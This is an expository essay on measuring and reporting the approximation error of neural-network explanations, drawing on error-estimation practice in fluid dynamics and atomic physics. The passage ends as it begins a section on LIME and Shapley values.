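# Measuring and Reporting the Error of Explanations of Neural Networks

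## What an explanation approximates and how it can be wrong

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers that training adjusts using examples, rather than from rules that a person wrote. Large networks contain billions of these numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them why the network flagged a loan application or finished a sentence as it did. An explanation method takes a trained network and returns a simpler description of what it computes or why it gave an output, such as a short set of rules or a score for each word of the input.

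An explanation is simpler than the network it describes, so it will usually be inaccurate somewhere. Its approximation error is the difference between its content and the quantity or process in the network that it represents. Two equally clear explanations can have very different approximation errors, which is one reason to publish the error along with the explanation.

### Neural networks in outline

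A neural network is a function f that turns an input x, such as an image or a sentence, into an output f(x), such as a probability for each possible next word. It computes this output in a series of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using coefficients called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers that pass through the layers are called activations, and they change with the input.

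Much work on explaining language models concerns the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network converts each token into a list of numbers. The path of these lists through the network is called the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens it to an "information highway". Layers read from the stream and add their results to it. An attention layer moves information between tokens. At each position, it computes a weight for each of the other positions it can draw on, then adds up information from them in those proportions. Several units called heads do this in parallel within the layer. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the activations by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers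 into zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Because each layer adds to the stream, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its state after layer ℓ as a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the converted input, and the formula leaves out a rescaling step. Measuring how much one layer contributed to the sum is complicated because later terms depend on earlier ones, so removing one term changes others too.

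### Four targets of explanation

Some explanations are surrogates, simple models that imitate the network's outputs. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict which of two recipes a person prefers, using the stated preferences of 54 people over 100 recipes. They then fitted short sets of logical rules to the networks' answers. The rules assign scores to properties of a recipe, and the recipe with the lower total is the predicted preference. A global surrogate covers every input on which people intend to use the network. A local surrogate covers only the inputs within some distance of a particular input, in this case a pair of recipes, so its rules need only reproduce the network's choices for pairs close to that one.

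Other explanations give each input feature a number, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to an output. A saliency map, for instance, gives every pixel of an image a number for how sensitive the classifier's output is to that pixel. Contribution can be defined in more than one way. Take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), and let the baseline, the reference input for the comparison, be (0, 0). Setting either feature back to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each removal has an effect of 1. The two effects add up to 2, although the output differs from its baseline value by only 1. A method that reports 1 for each feature and a method that reports one half for each can both be correct under their own definitions of contribution, so an attribution has an error only relative to a stated definition.

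A third target is the network's internal activations. Individual neurons, the entries in a list of activations, tend to be hard to interpret because they respond in several unrelated contexts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model trained to approximate the list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) applies SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. In a manual inspection of 50 random neurons and 50 random features, the features were much easier to interpret. The reconstruction error is the part of the activations that the sum fails to reproduce.

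The most ambitious explanations describe the mechanism, the internal steps that lead to an output. Barez and colleagues describe how a small transformer with two attention layers predicts that C follows the tokens A B C A B. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position that holds C also carries information about B. At the final B, a head in the second layer gives a high weight to the position carrying that information and so retrieves C. The two heads form a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. In larger networks, the mechanism behind the same behaviour is more complex.

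Fidelity is how closely the outputs predicted by an explanation, such as a surrogate model, match the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Anyone who can run both can measure it. Faithfulness is how well an explanation, such as a circuit, matches the computation the network performs, and there is no single test for it. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys the mathematical definitions in the literature and treats the two words as synonyms. It also reports that a property called robustness in one paper may be called stability, or even fidelity, in another. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

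### Expected and worst-case error

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a second function g with the same inputs and outputs as f. Write δ(x) for the distance between the two outputs on input x, for example the absolute difference between two numbers. If D is a probability distribution over inputs, the expected error is the average distance:

$$\text{expected error} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\delta(x)]$$

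The worst-case error is the largest distance over all inputs (strictly, the smallest number that no distance exceeds):

$$\text{worst-case error} = \sup_{x}\, \delta(x)$$

The expected error never exceeds the worst-case error, whatever the distribution D. By definition, the distance on every input is at most the worst-case error, so the average distance is too.

The expected error can be much smaller than the worst-case error. Suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs, and the explanation g agrees with the network f on 99 of them and is off by 1 on the last. The expected error is (99 × 0 + 1 × 1)/100 = 0.01, while the worst-case error is 1. This explanation may be good enough for someone who wants a rough picture of the network's usual behaviour, but it is useless for a safety decision that depends on the last input.

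The expected error also belongs to the distribution as much as to the explanation. If conditions change and the hundredth input starts to make up half of all cases, the expected error rises to 0.5, although neither f nor g has changed. And a test may miss the problem altogether: a random choice of 20 of the 100 inputs leaves out the bad one four times in five, and both errors then appear to be zero. A test set gives an estimate of the expected error and only a lower limit on the worst-case error. (Rao also proves limits on how small these errors can be for an explanation of a given complexity.)

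Rao's definition fits surrogates well, but a list of attributions does not by itself predict an output, as Subhash and colleagues point out, so its scores must be compared with some other quantity. Barez and colleagues compare them with the effect of an intervention. If a(S, x) is the score that a method gives to a set of components S on input x, and s(S, x) is the measured change in the output when an experimenter alters those components, the "effect-size error" is the average of |a(S, x) − s(S, x)| over inputs.

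### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activations, usually with zeros or with their average over a dataset. The rest of the network then runs normally, and the experimenter measures the change in the output. Activation patching instead overwrites the activations with values from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, runs the Colosseum prompt with one layer's activations replaced by the saved ones, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are in English and about a landmark's location, so a large shift points to parts of the network that deal with which landmark is named. Zeroing the same layer could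 disrupt the output for many reasons, including damage to the network's handling of English.

Patching can be done in two directions. Noising puts activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run to test which components are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test which components are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. To see why, suppose the output C depends on two components A and B, each with the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

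| How C combines A and B | C, clean run | C, corrupted run | C after noising A alone | C after denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A + B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the AND case, noising A breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it because B is still corrupted. In the OR case, noising either A or B alone changes nothing because the other is enough to produce the behaviour. An experimenter who noised one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the output depends only on A and B. Noising and denoising agree only in the additive case, which *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) studies alongside AND and OR.

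OR-like structures occur in real transformers. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which contribute little until an experimenter disables another head and then take over part of its work. In one case they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation showed only the remaining 30%. The choice of prompts also affects the result, since patching can only reveal components that handle the difference between the two prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that results are sensitive to such details and recommends corrupted prompts that resemble the network's ordinary inputs. An intervention effect is therefore a sound measurement of the intervention but only an approximation of how much a component contributes.

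### Sources of error

Modelling error remains even with unlimited data and computing, because the explanation's form or assumptions do not fit the network. For example, every straight line differs from the curve x² by at least 1/2 somewhere in the range from −1 to 1. Fossemò and colleagues allow for this error in their definitions, which count a rule set as an approximation of the network if its error is close to the lowest that any candidate rule set achieves. That lowest error may still be large, in which case even the best available explanation is a poor one.

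Sampling error comes from estimating a quantity on a finite number of inputs or random draws, and numerical error comes from computing a formula approximately. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, show both errors in plots of how a model's prediction varies with one feature. A partial dependence plot fixes that feature at a value and averages the prediction over the other features as they occur in a dataset. With n rows of data, the variance of this average falls as 1/n, so four times the data halves the typical sampling error. An accumulated local effects plot divides the feature's range into intervals and adds up the average change in the prediction across each. Using a finite number of intervals leaves a numerical error, which Heiß and colleagues call "discretization bias". Narrower intervals reduce this error, but each contains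 fewer rows of data, so the sampling error can grow. Their analysis also includes model bias and model variance, which compare the model with the process that generated the data. These two terms are unnecessary if the goal is only to learn what this particular model computes.

The total error of an explanation can sometimes be separated by source. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how much individual training examples influenced a language model, and writes its error as a sum of three differences. The first is a sampling error from randomly compressing the data. The second is a numerical error from discarding small terms. The third is a modelling error from using only the network's final layer, and more computation cannot remove it. The differences can be positive or negative, so they can partly cancel, and a small total does not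 guarantee that each part is small.

Mechanism mismatch is harder to detect, because an explanation can reproduce every output and still describe the wrong steps. For example, two sorting algorithms return the same list for every input, but a description of how one works is false for the other. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses this comparison to introduce a problem with transcoders, which predict a network layer's output from its input using a few readable features. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) follows computations through a "replacement model" in which a component of this kind replaces the MLP layers, so its findings strictly apply to that model and not necessarily to the original network.

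Olah tested a transcoder on a tiny network that computes absolute values as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On varied data, the transcoder recovered those two pieces almost exactly. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature just for that input, although the network does not treat it specially. Olah presents the result as preliminary and notes that a transcoder has to match the network's activations after every step, which rules out many other ways of computing the output. However, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that a variant spanning several layers can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps while still matching the network's behaviour.

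The last source of error is labeling. SAE features have no names, so a person or a language model labels each one by looking at the inputs that activate it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears in any other context in the dataset, the label will probably omit this condition and still get a perfect score when checked on the same data. In an informal test in that paper, roughly half of the features examined had near-perfect labels, and the rest had labels that were too broad to varying degrees. Labels can also be plainly wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs" that responded to the word "Hates" in film titles and did not activate on sample texts written to fit the label.

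A feature can also be broader than its natural label. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared SAE features with letters of the alphabet across 936 SAE-letter pairs. The feature closely matched the letter in only 5% of pairs. In 55%, it covered nearly all of the letter's tokens, but its full set of tokens was typically 2.7 times as large as the letter's and closer to "this letter somewhere near the start". Tests on held-out examples did not reveal the difference, and the paper recommends scoring such labels on the network's entire vocabulary.

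## How the physical sciences estimate and report approximation error

Engineers who simulate the air around a wing and physicists who calculate the energy of an atom also rely on approximate computer solutions, because they can seldom solve their equations exactly. Over the past century they have developed ways to estimate the error in these solutions, and since 1986 some of their journals have refused papers that omit the estimate.

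### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

Verification means checking that a computer has solved the chosen equations correctly. Validation means checking, usually against experiments, that those equations describe the real system well enough. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, treats verification as a mathematical problem and validation as a physical one. Uncertainty quantification is the wider task of estimating numerically every source of doubt about a result, including the input data and the equations.

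A calculation can match an experiment because two errors happen to cancel, and then it will probably fail on the next problem, where they don't. Tennyson (2016), in *Uncertainty Quantification in calculations of molecular processes*, reports many such cases in molecular physics and calls them the "right answer for the wrong reasons". Engineers therefore try to establish the numerical error before comparing the final answer with an experiment.

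Part of that error comes from rounding, because of which a computer may give 0.9999999 for 3 × (1/3). Another part comes from iterative methods, which approach a solution in repeated steps and stop before they reach it. Engineers work hardest to estimate discretization error, which arises because a program replaces a continuous flow with values on a grid of cells.

### Richardson extrapolation

Smaller cells reduce the discretization error but take more computing. If the solution is smooth and the cells are already small enough, the error shrinks as a power of the cell size h:

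$$f(h) \approx f_0 + g\,h^p$$

Here f(h) is the computed quantity, $f_0$ is its value in the exact solution of the equations, g is an unknown constant, and p is the order of accuracy. With p = 2, halving the cell size divides the error by four.

Two runs are enough to estimate $f_0$ if p is known. Let $f_1$ be the result on the fine grid and $f_2$ the result on a grid whose cells are r times as large. Writing the formula for both runs and eliminating g gives

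$$f_0 \approx f_1 + \frac{f_1 - f_2}{r^p - 1}$$

Lewis Fry Richardson published this method in 1910 and used it on the stresses in a masonry dam, working out both solutions by hand.

The area under the curve x² between 0 and 1 makes a simple test, because the right answer is 1/3. Approximating the area by one straight-edged strip gives 0.5, and two strips give 0.375. This method has order 2, so the extrapolated value is 0.375 + (0.375 − 0.5)/3 = 0.3333. The calculation reveals that 0.375 is about 0.042 too high without using the true answer. (Some attributions are integrals that a computer approximates by a sum, so the same kind of refinement can be applied to them.)

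A third run shows whether the assumed order is right. When the cell size changes by the same factor r each time,

$$p = \frac{\ln\left[(f_3 - f_2)/(f_2 - f_1)\right]}{\ln r}$$

Four strips give an area of 0.34375. The first refinement changed the result by 0.125 and the second by 0.03125, a quarter as much, so the observed order p is 2, as expected. If the observed order is close to the method's theoretical order, the grids are probably fine enough for the formula to hold.

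### The grid convergence index

Many authors report only the percentage difference between the solutions on two grids, which can be very misleading. In an example from Roy, a 5% difference corresponds to an error of about 0.7% for a third-order method with cells halved in size, but about 9% for a first-order method with a grid refinement ratio of r = 1.5. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, points out that an author could also make the difference small by choosing two nearly identical grids.

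Patrick Roache proposed a uniform measure, the grid convergence index (GCI), in *Perspective* (1994):

$$\text{GCI} = F_s \, \frac{|f_1 - f_2|}{|f_1|} \, \frac{1}{r^p - 1}$$

Apart from the safety factor $F_s$, this is the size of the Richardson correction as a fraction of the fine-grid result. The safety factor is included because the exact solution may lie on either side of the extrapolated value, so a band that reaches only as far as that value has about an even chance of being too narrow. Roache recommended a factor of 3 for two grids, where the author has to assume p, and 1.25 for three grids if the observed order agrees with theory.

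The *Journal of Fluids Engineering*'s *Editorial Policy Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy* and its accompanying procedure apply the index to turbulent flow over a backward-facing step, a sudden drop in the floor of a channel. The flow separates from the floor at the edge of the step and rejoins it further along. The quantity of interest is the distance from the step to that point, called the reattachment length and expressed as a dimensionless number.

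| Grid | Cells | Relative cell size | Reattachment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 18,000 | 1 | 6.063 |
| Medium | 8,000 | 1.5 | 5.972 |
| Coarse | 4,500 | 2 | 5.863 |

The calculation then runs as follows.

1. Find the refinement factors. The simulation is two-dimensional, so cell size goes as the square root of cell area. The factors are √(18,000/8,000) = 1.5 between the fine and medium grids and √(8,000/4,500) = 1.333 between the medium and coarse grids. The procedure recommends factors above 1.3, a threshold based on experience.
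2. Find the observed order. The two factors differ, so the short formula for p does not apply. The three-run version of the same reasoning requires

$$\frac{f_3 - f_2}{r_{32}^p - 1} = r_{21}^p \, \frac{f_2 - f_1}{r_{21}^p - 1}$$

   where $r_{21}$ = 1.5 and $r_{32}$ = 1.333. A computer solves this by trial and correction and finds p = 1.53.

3. Extrapolate. Since 1.5 raised to the power 1.53 is about 1.86, the estimate for infinitely small cells is 6.063 + 0.091/0.86, or about 6.17.
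4. Compute the index. The fine and medium results differ by 1.5%, so the GCI is 1.25 × 1.5% / 0.86 = 2.2%.

The author reports a length of 6.063 with a numerical uncertainty of 2.2%, or about 0.13 in either direction.

That figure leaves out modelling error, as the procedure notes. The smallest eddies in a turbulent flow are usually too small for the grid, so engineers approximate their effect with formulas. Refining the grid brings the result closer to what those formulas predict, even if the real flow behaves differently. Tennyson gives an example involving H₃⁺, an ion of three hydrogen atoms. Two numerical methods applied to the same model put one of its resonances, an energy at which it can briefly capture an electron, at 9.1 and 9.12 electronvolts (eV). A fuller model put it at 8.74 eV, so the close agreement between the first two results did not reveal the much larger error they shared.

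Extrapolation can also fail because the formula $f_0 + g h^p$ only describes a quantity that moves steadily in one direction as the cells shrink. In another example in the Journal of Fluids Engineering procedure, a velocity goes from 6.0909 on the coarse grid to 5.9624 on the medium one and back up to 6.0042 on the fine one. No choice of g and a positive p fits those three numbers. The recommended formula takes absolute values, so it still produces an index of only 0.5%.

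Along one velocity profile in a turbulent flow, such oscillation occurred at 20% of the 22 points, and the observed order at individual points ranged from 0.012 to 8.47. In a laminar (smooth) flow, it occurred at 80% of the points. The recommended procedure is to average the order over the whole profile and, where possible, report how often oscillation occurs. Shock waves also cause problems because the theory assumes smooth solutions. According to Roy, no safety factor is certain to be large enough if the grids are far too coarse. The index has performed better on finer grids. In one set of tests that Roy cites, which used at least sixteen grids for each flow problem, a safety factor of 1.25 worked well.

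Roy also distinguishes among error estimates (such as "most likely −5%"), error bands (such as "within 8% with 95% confidence") and guaranteed bounds. The GCI gives a band. For complex problems, guaranteed bounds are often too wide to be useful.

### Manufactured solutions

Grid refinement cannot reveal every programming mistake, because a program with a wrong term in its equations may converge smoothly to the wrong answer. Comparing its output with an exact solution could expose the mistake, but few exact solutions exist for complicated equations, and these are often too simple to test every term. For example, when fluid flows between a fixed plate and a sliding one, its velocity changes linearly across the gap, so the second derivative of velocity is zero. The term for internal friction depends on that derivative, so a program that handles the term wrongly could still pass the test.

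In the method of manufactured solutions, a tester chooses a solution first and then derives a problem that it solves. Suppose a program solves equations of the form u″ + u² = s(x), where s is given and u is unknown. Solving for u is hard in general, so the tester picks a solution, say u = sin x, and substitutes it into the left-hand side to get s(x) = sin²x − sin x. The tester then gives the program this s and the matching boundary values, knowing that the output should be sin x.

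The next step is to run the program on several grids and measure how fast the error falls. The error of a second-order program should fall to about a quarter each time the grid spacing halves. If the error only halves, something is wrong, even if the output looks plausible. Roy ranks this as the most rigorous of four kinds of test, and an expert's judgement of whether the output looks right as the least rigorous.

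Roy describes a test of two fluid-flow programs, Premo and Wind, on the Euler equations, which govern flow without friction. The testers built the density, velocity and pressure from sines and cosines and derived the extra terms that make these functions an exact solution. They then ran both programs on five grids, from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points. The errors fell at close to the expected second-order rate, which verified the programs for the options tested.

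The chosen answer need not be physically realistic, but it should be smooth and make every term of the equations contribute. Testers must be able to add terms to the program, and they need a new test for each option that changes the equations. Checking one program against another is easier but weaker, since both may contain the same mistake. Researchers also fix the answer first when they test explanations on networks with a known mechanism.

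### A convergence table for helium

Atomic physicists often know their equations better than engineers do, and they can make the numerical error very small. The Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, cannot be solved exactly for the two electrons of helium, so physicists approximate the solution by a sum of N simpler functions and adjust the coefficients. As N grows, the calculated energy of the ground state (the state of lowest energy) is guaranteed to approach the exact value from above.

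Drake (2016), in *Uncertainty Estimates for Atomic Structure Calculations*, shows how the energy settles. These are some of the rows, in atomic units (one unit is about 27.2 eV):

| Number of functions | Energy |
|---|---|
| 269 | −2.903 724 377 029 560 058 400 |
| 676 | −2.903 724 377 034 116 928 328 |
| 1,351 | −2.903 724 377 034 119 596 137 |
| 1,809 | −2.903 724 377 034 119 598 206 |
| 2,067 | −2.903 724 377 034 119 598 286 |
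| 2,358 | −2.903 724 377 034 119 598 305 |
| Extrapolated | −2.903 724 377 034 119 598 311(1) |

The (1) means an uncertainty of 1 in the last digit. A reader can check the extrapolation from the table. The last two steps changed the final digits by 80 and then by 19, roughly a quarter as much. If each further step is a quarter of the one before, the remaining steps add up to about 6, which raises the final digits from 305 to 311. A larger calculation by Charles Schwartz, with 10,259 functions, gave final digits of 311.159, within the stated uncertainty. Another calculation in Drake's comparison used 24,497 functions but was less accurate than the one with 2,358, so size alone is a poor guide to accuracy.

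The choice of model matters far more than these last digits. The Hartree–Fock approximation, which treats each electron as moving in the average field of the other, gives about −2.862 for helium no matter how precisely it is solved. The difference of 0.042 units, or about 1.1 eV, is entirely modelling error and is more than forty times the typical thermal energy at room temperature.

A solution calculated to many decimal places has a modelling error too, because the equation leaves out relativity and the quantum behaviour of the electromagnetic field. Chung, Braams and colleagues (2016), in *Uncertainty Estimates for Theoretical Atomic and Molecular Data*, note that physicists know the solution of this equation to 35 or more significant figures. Yet the energy needed to remove an electron from a real helium atom is still uncertain by an estimated 36 megahertz, about six parts in a billion,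 because of small effects that the theory does not yet fully include.

### Combining independent uncertainties

When a result depends on several uncertain quantities, physicists need a rule for combining them. The standard reference is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), known as the GUM, short for *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*. Its authors, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, express each uncertainty as a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If a result y depends on inputs $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ whose errors are independent, then

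$$u(y)^2 = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 u(x_i)^2$$

where $u(x_i)$ is the uncertainty of an input and the derivative measures how strongly the result responds to it. For a plain sum the derivatives all equal 1, so the squares of the uncertainties simply add up. Uncertainties of 3 and 4 combine to 5 rather than 7, because independent errors sometimes cancel. If the two errors always moved together, the answer would be 7, and the general rule has an extra term, the covariance, for such links.

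The GUM describes two ways to evaluate individual uncertainties. A Type A evaluation uses statistics on repeated observations. A Type B evaluation uses anything else, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification or experience with similar instruments. The labels refer to the method of evaluation, not the kind of error. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) explains that a systematic effect can be evaluated in either way. But repeated measurements with the same faulty ruler all have the same bias, so Type A statistics on them will miss it. Rerunning a calculation likewise fails to reveal modelling error, because the assumptions stay the same.

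### An error budget for lithium

An error budget lists each contribution to a result with its own uncertainty. Drake presents one for the energy that lifts lithium's outer electron from the 2s state to the 3s state, measured in inverse centimetres, a common unit in spectroscopy. The fine-structure constant, α, sets the strength of electromagnetic effects. It is about 1/137, so terms with higher powers of α tend to be smaller.

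| Contribution | Value | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Basic energy, nucleus held still | 27,206.492 847 9 | 0.000 000 5 |
| Motion of the nucleus | −2.295 854 362 | 0.000 000 002 |
| Motion of the nucleus, second order | 0.000 165 977 4 | not stated |
| α² (relativity) | 2.089 120 | 0.000 023 |
| α² with nuclear motion | −0.000 003 457 | 0.000 000 009 |
| α³ | −0.187 03 | 0.000 26 |
| α³ with nuclear motion | 0.000 009 74 | 0.000 000 13 |
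| α⁴ (estimated) | −0.005 7 | 0.000 6 |
| α⁵ (estimated) | 0.000 52 | 0.000 13 |
| Size of the nucleus | −0.000 390 | 0.000 010 |
| **Calculated total** | **27,206.093 7** | **0.000 6** |
| **Measured value** | **27,206.094 082** | **0.000 006** |

The calculated and measured values differ by about 0.0004, which is within the stated uncertainty. Squaring the listed uncertainties, adding them and taking the square root gives about 0.00067, slightly more than the printed 0.0006. The α⁴ term accounts for about four-fifths of the sum of squares, so a physicist who wants a better prediction should work on that term rather than calculate more digits of the basic energy.

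This budget covers some modelling error, which the grid convergence index does not. Physicists had not fully calculated the α⁴ and α⁵ terms for lithium, so they estimated the missing contributions and included them with an uncertainty. They could do this because the theory's corrections form a series with a known order of importance, which a turbulence model does not have.

Chung and colleagues advise estimating every major correction separately, because a sum can hide accidental cancellations. They also recommend repeating a calculation by a different method where possible. However, an error budget can include only effects that somebody has thought of. Drake also stresses that uncertainty estimates "are estimates, not rigorous error bounds".

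### Error statements as a condition of publication

The *Journal of Fluids Engineering* adopted its first policy on numerical accuracy in 1986 and expanded it in 1993. Under the 1993 version, the journal considers a numerical paper only if it tests for discretization error and estimates accuracy. Authors must describe their numerical method precisely, use one that is at least second-order in space, and show results on significantly different grids. They must also state when they stop iterating and estimate the resulting error. "Reasonable agreement" with experimental data is not enough to justify a calculation on a single grid, especially if the model has adjustable parameters. The editors acknowledged that this testing could take considerable work and that many practical calculations would still use a single grid, but they did not want to publish those calculations in an archival journal.

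The 2008 revision added the step-by-step procedure described above. It recommends that authors report the observed order along with the error estimates and draw error bars on computed curves, as experimenters do. As an incentive to use the grid convergence index, it provides that reviewers will not challenge that choice of method. Authors may use another method, but reviewers will then judge whether it is adequate. Roache had already pointed out in *Perspective* that the formulas are simple enough for editors and reviewers to apply if authors are reluctant to do so.

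The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) introduced a rule for all its journals in January 1994. According to AIAA's *Editorial Policy Statement on Numerical and Experimental Accuracy*, the journals reject numerical papers that do not adequately address the accuracy of their results and experimental papers that do not adequately present the accuracy of their data. Researchers who run simulations should give evidence that the code has been verified and quantify the errors from finite cells and time steps. Experimenters should estimate systematic and random uncertainty and report the total with its confidence level. Each journal's editors decide how strictly to apply the policy. The numerical part covers only how accurately the equations were solved, and editors consider the choice of equations separately.

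In a 2011 editorial quoted by Tennyson, *Physical Review A*, a journal of atomic physics, complained that theorists often submitted numbers without uncertainties, although it would seldom accept a laboratory measurement without them. Its requirement for uncertainty estimates is narrower than those of the engineering journals, and applies mainly to papers that offer benchmark results, which others will use as reference data to check less accurate methods. Five years later, Tennyson reported that uncertainty estimates were "still not the norm" in calculations of molecular structure, where researchers usually just compared their results with experiment.

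These policies require authors to estimate their error, but they do not ensure that the estimate is right. Whether similar rules would suit explanations of neural networks depends partly on how well researchers can judge their own errors, and physics has a long record of such judgments.

### How accurate published uncertainties have been

In 1912 the physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron using drops of oil. Fifteen years later his value was found to be off by 0.6%, three times his stated standard deviation, because he had used a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. Henrion and Fischhoff discuss this case in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986, reprinted 2002). They compared older measurements of physical constants with later, more precise ones and counted how often the new value fell more than 2.3 stated standard deviations from the old. This fraction,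 which they called the surprise index, should be about 2% if errors follow the normal distribution and the stated uncertainties are right.

According to a summary of their results on the blog Overcoming Bias, the index was 7% among 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, it ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

W. J. Youden, a statistician at the US National Bureau of Standards, explained in *Systematic Errors* (1961) why two laboratories can each obtain closely clustered readings and still disagree by far more than the spread of either set. Suppose an experiment has ten small systematic errors of equal size, each as likely to push the result up as down. The errors add up to at least four times the size of a single one in about a third of experiments, and to at least six times in about one in nine. Repeating the experiment with the same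 apparatus does not reduce this total, because the ten errors stay the same.

Bailey's much larger study covered 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by the combined uncertainty, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared uncertainties, as in the GUM. The table gives the share of pairs that differed by more than two and more than five combined uncertainties.

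| Field | More than 2 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from the normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Moderate disagreements were several times as common as they should have been, and extreme ones were at least tens of thousands of times as common. The fundamental constants did worse than ordinary particle properties, even though they had received more attention.

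Selective publication might explain part of the pattern, if surprising results are easier to publish. But it cannot explain why the most disagreements occurred in comparisons between laboratories, where each laboratory measured the same sample without knowing the expected value or the others' results. In particle and nuclear physics, Bailey found that measurements published close together in time agreed better than those published far apart, a sign that shared methods or expectations hid some of the error.

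Some errors come from causes that nobody has considered, so the error budget has no entry for them. For the first five years of experiments at LEP, a particle collider near Geneva, physicists did not know that local trains affected their measurements of the mass of the Z boson. Current leaking from the railway line flowed through the vacuum pipe and changed the collider's magnetic field.

Better calibration is possible in some settings. Extreme disagreements were much rarer when Bailey looked only at the six most active national laboratories and at physical standards such as length and mass. But the same laboratories did no better than others on chemical analyses, such as measuring the amount of mercury in salmon. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports that weather forecasters also judge their uncertainty well, and attributes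 this to the large number of similar forecasts they make and the quick feedback they get.

A field where feedback is slow can use its past record to correct its stated uncertainties. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a model in which the true standard deviation exceeds the stated one by a random factor. When the model is fitted to past physical and environmental measurements, the estimated chance of an error larger than two stated standard deviations is about 25%, compared with 5% under the normal distribution. For forecasts of population and energy use, it is almost 50%. But widening every uncertainty also makes good measurements less informative. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, treats the choice between safety and precision as a central problem in evaluating uncertainty.

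Henrion and Fischhoff quote the statistician Churchill Eisenhart's remark that "a reported value whose accuracy is entirely unknown is worthless". Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, agree that assessing uncertainty is crucial to measurement, but point out that many measurement results include no numerical estimate of it. They use the history of speed-of-light measurements to argue that investigating what could have gone wrong is valuable even if it does not produce a number.

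## Error in local linear explanations and Shapley values

LIME and SHAP are two of the most popular methods for explaining individual predictions. Both run the network on randomly altered versions of an input, so users can estimate the sampling error from the spread of results across repeated runs. Like many error bars in physics, these estimates leave out the effect of anything that stays the same from one run to the next. That includes the method of altering the input, which can change the explanation far more than sampling does.

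### LIME

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It fits a local surrogate to the network around one input x, in four steps.

1. Make many altered copies of x, known as perturbations, by switching some of its features off at random. For an image, a feature is usually a patch of neighbouring pixels.
2. Run the network on each copy z and record the output f(z).
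3. Give each copy a weight π(z) that falls with its distance D from x. A common choice is exp(−D²/w²), where w sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, so that copies close to x count for more.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, write the last step as choosing the coefficients φ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\left[f(z) - \phi^\top z\right]^2$$

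Here z is a list with a one for each feature that is on and a zero for each feature that is off. The coefficients φ are the explanation, and φᵀz is the sum of the coefficients of the features that are on. In practice there is usually a constant term as well.

### A machine with a backup generator

A linear model cannot represent an interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. *Getting explainability right part 2*, a blog post by the AI company Faculty, illustrates this with a factory machine that is certain to fail if its generator and backup generator both fail. The example has a third feature for other faults, but two features are enough to work out the errors by hand.

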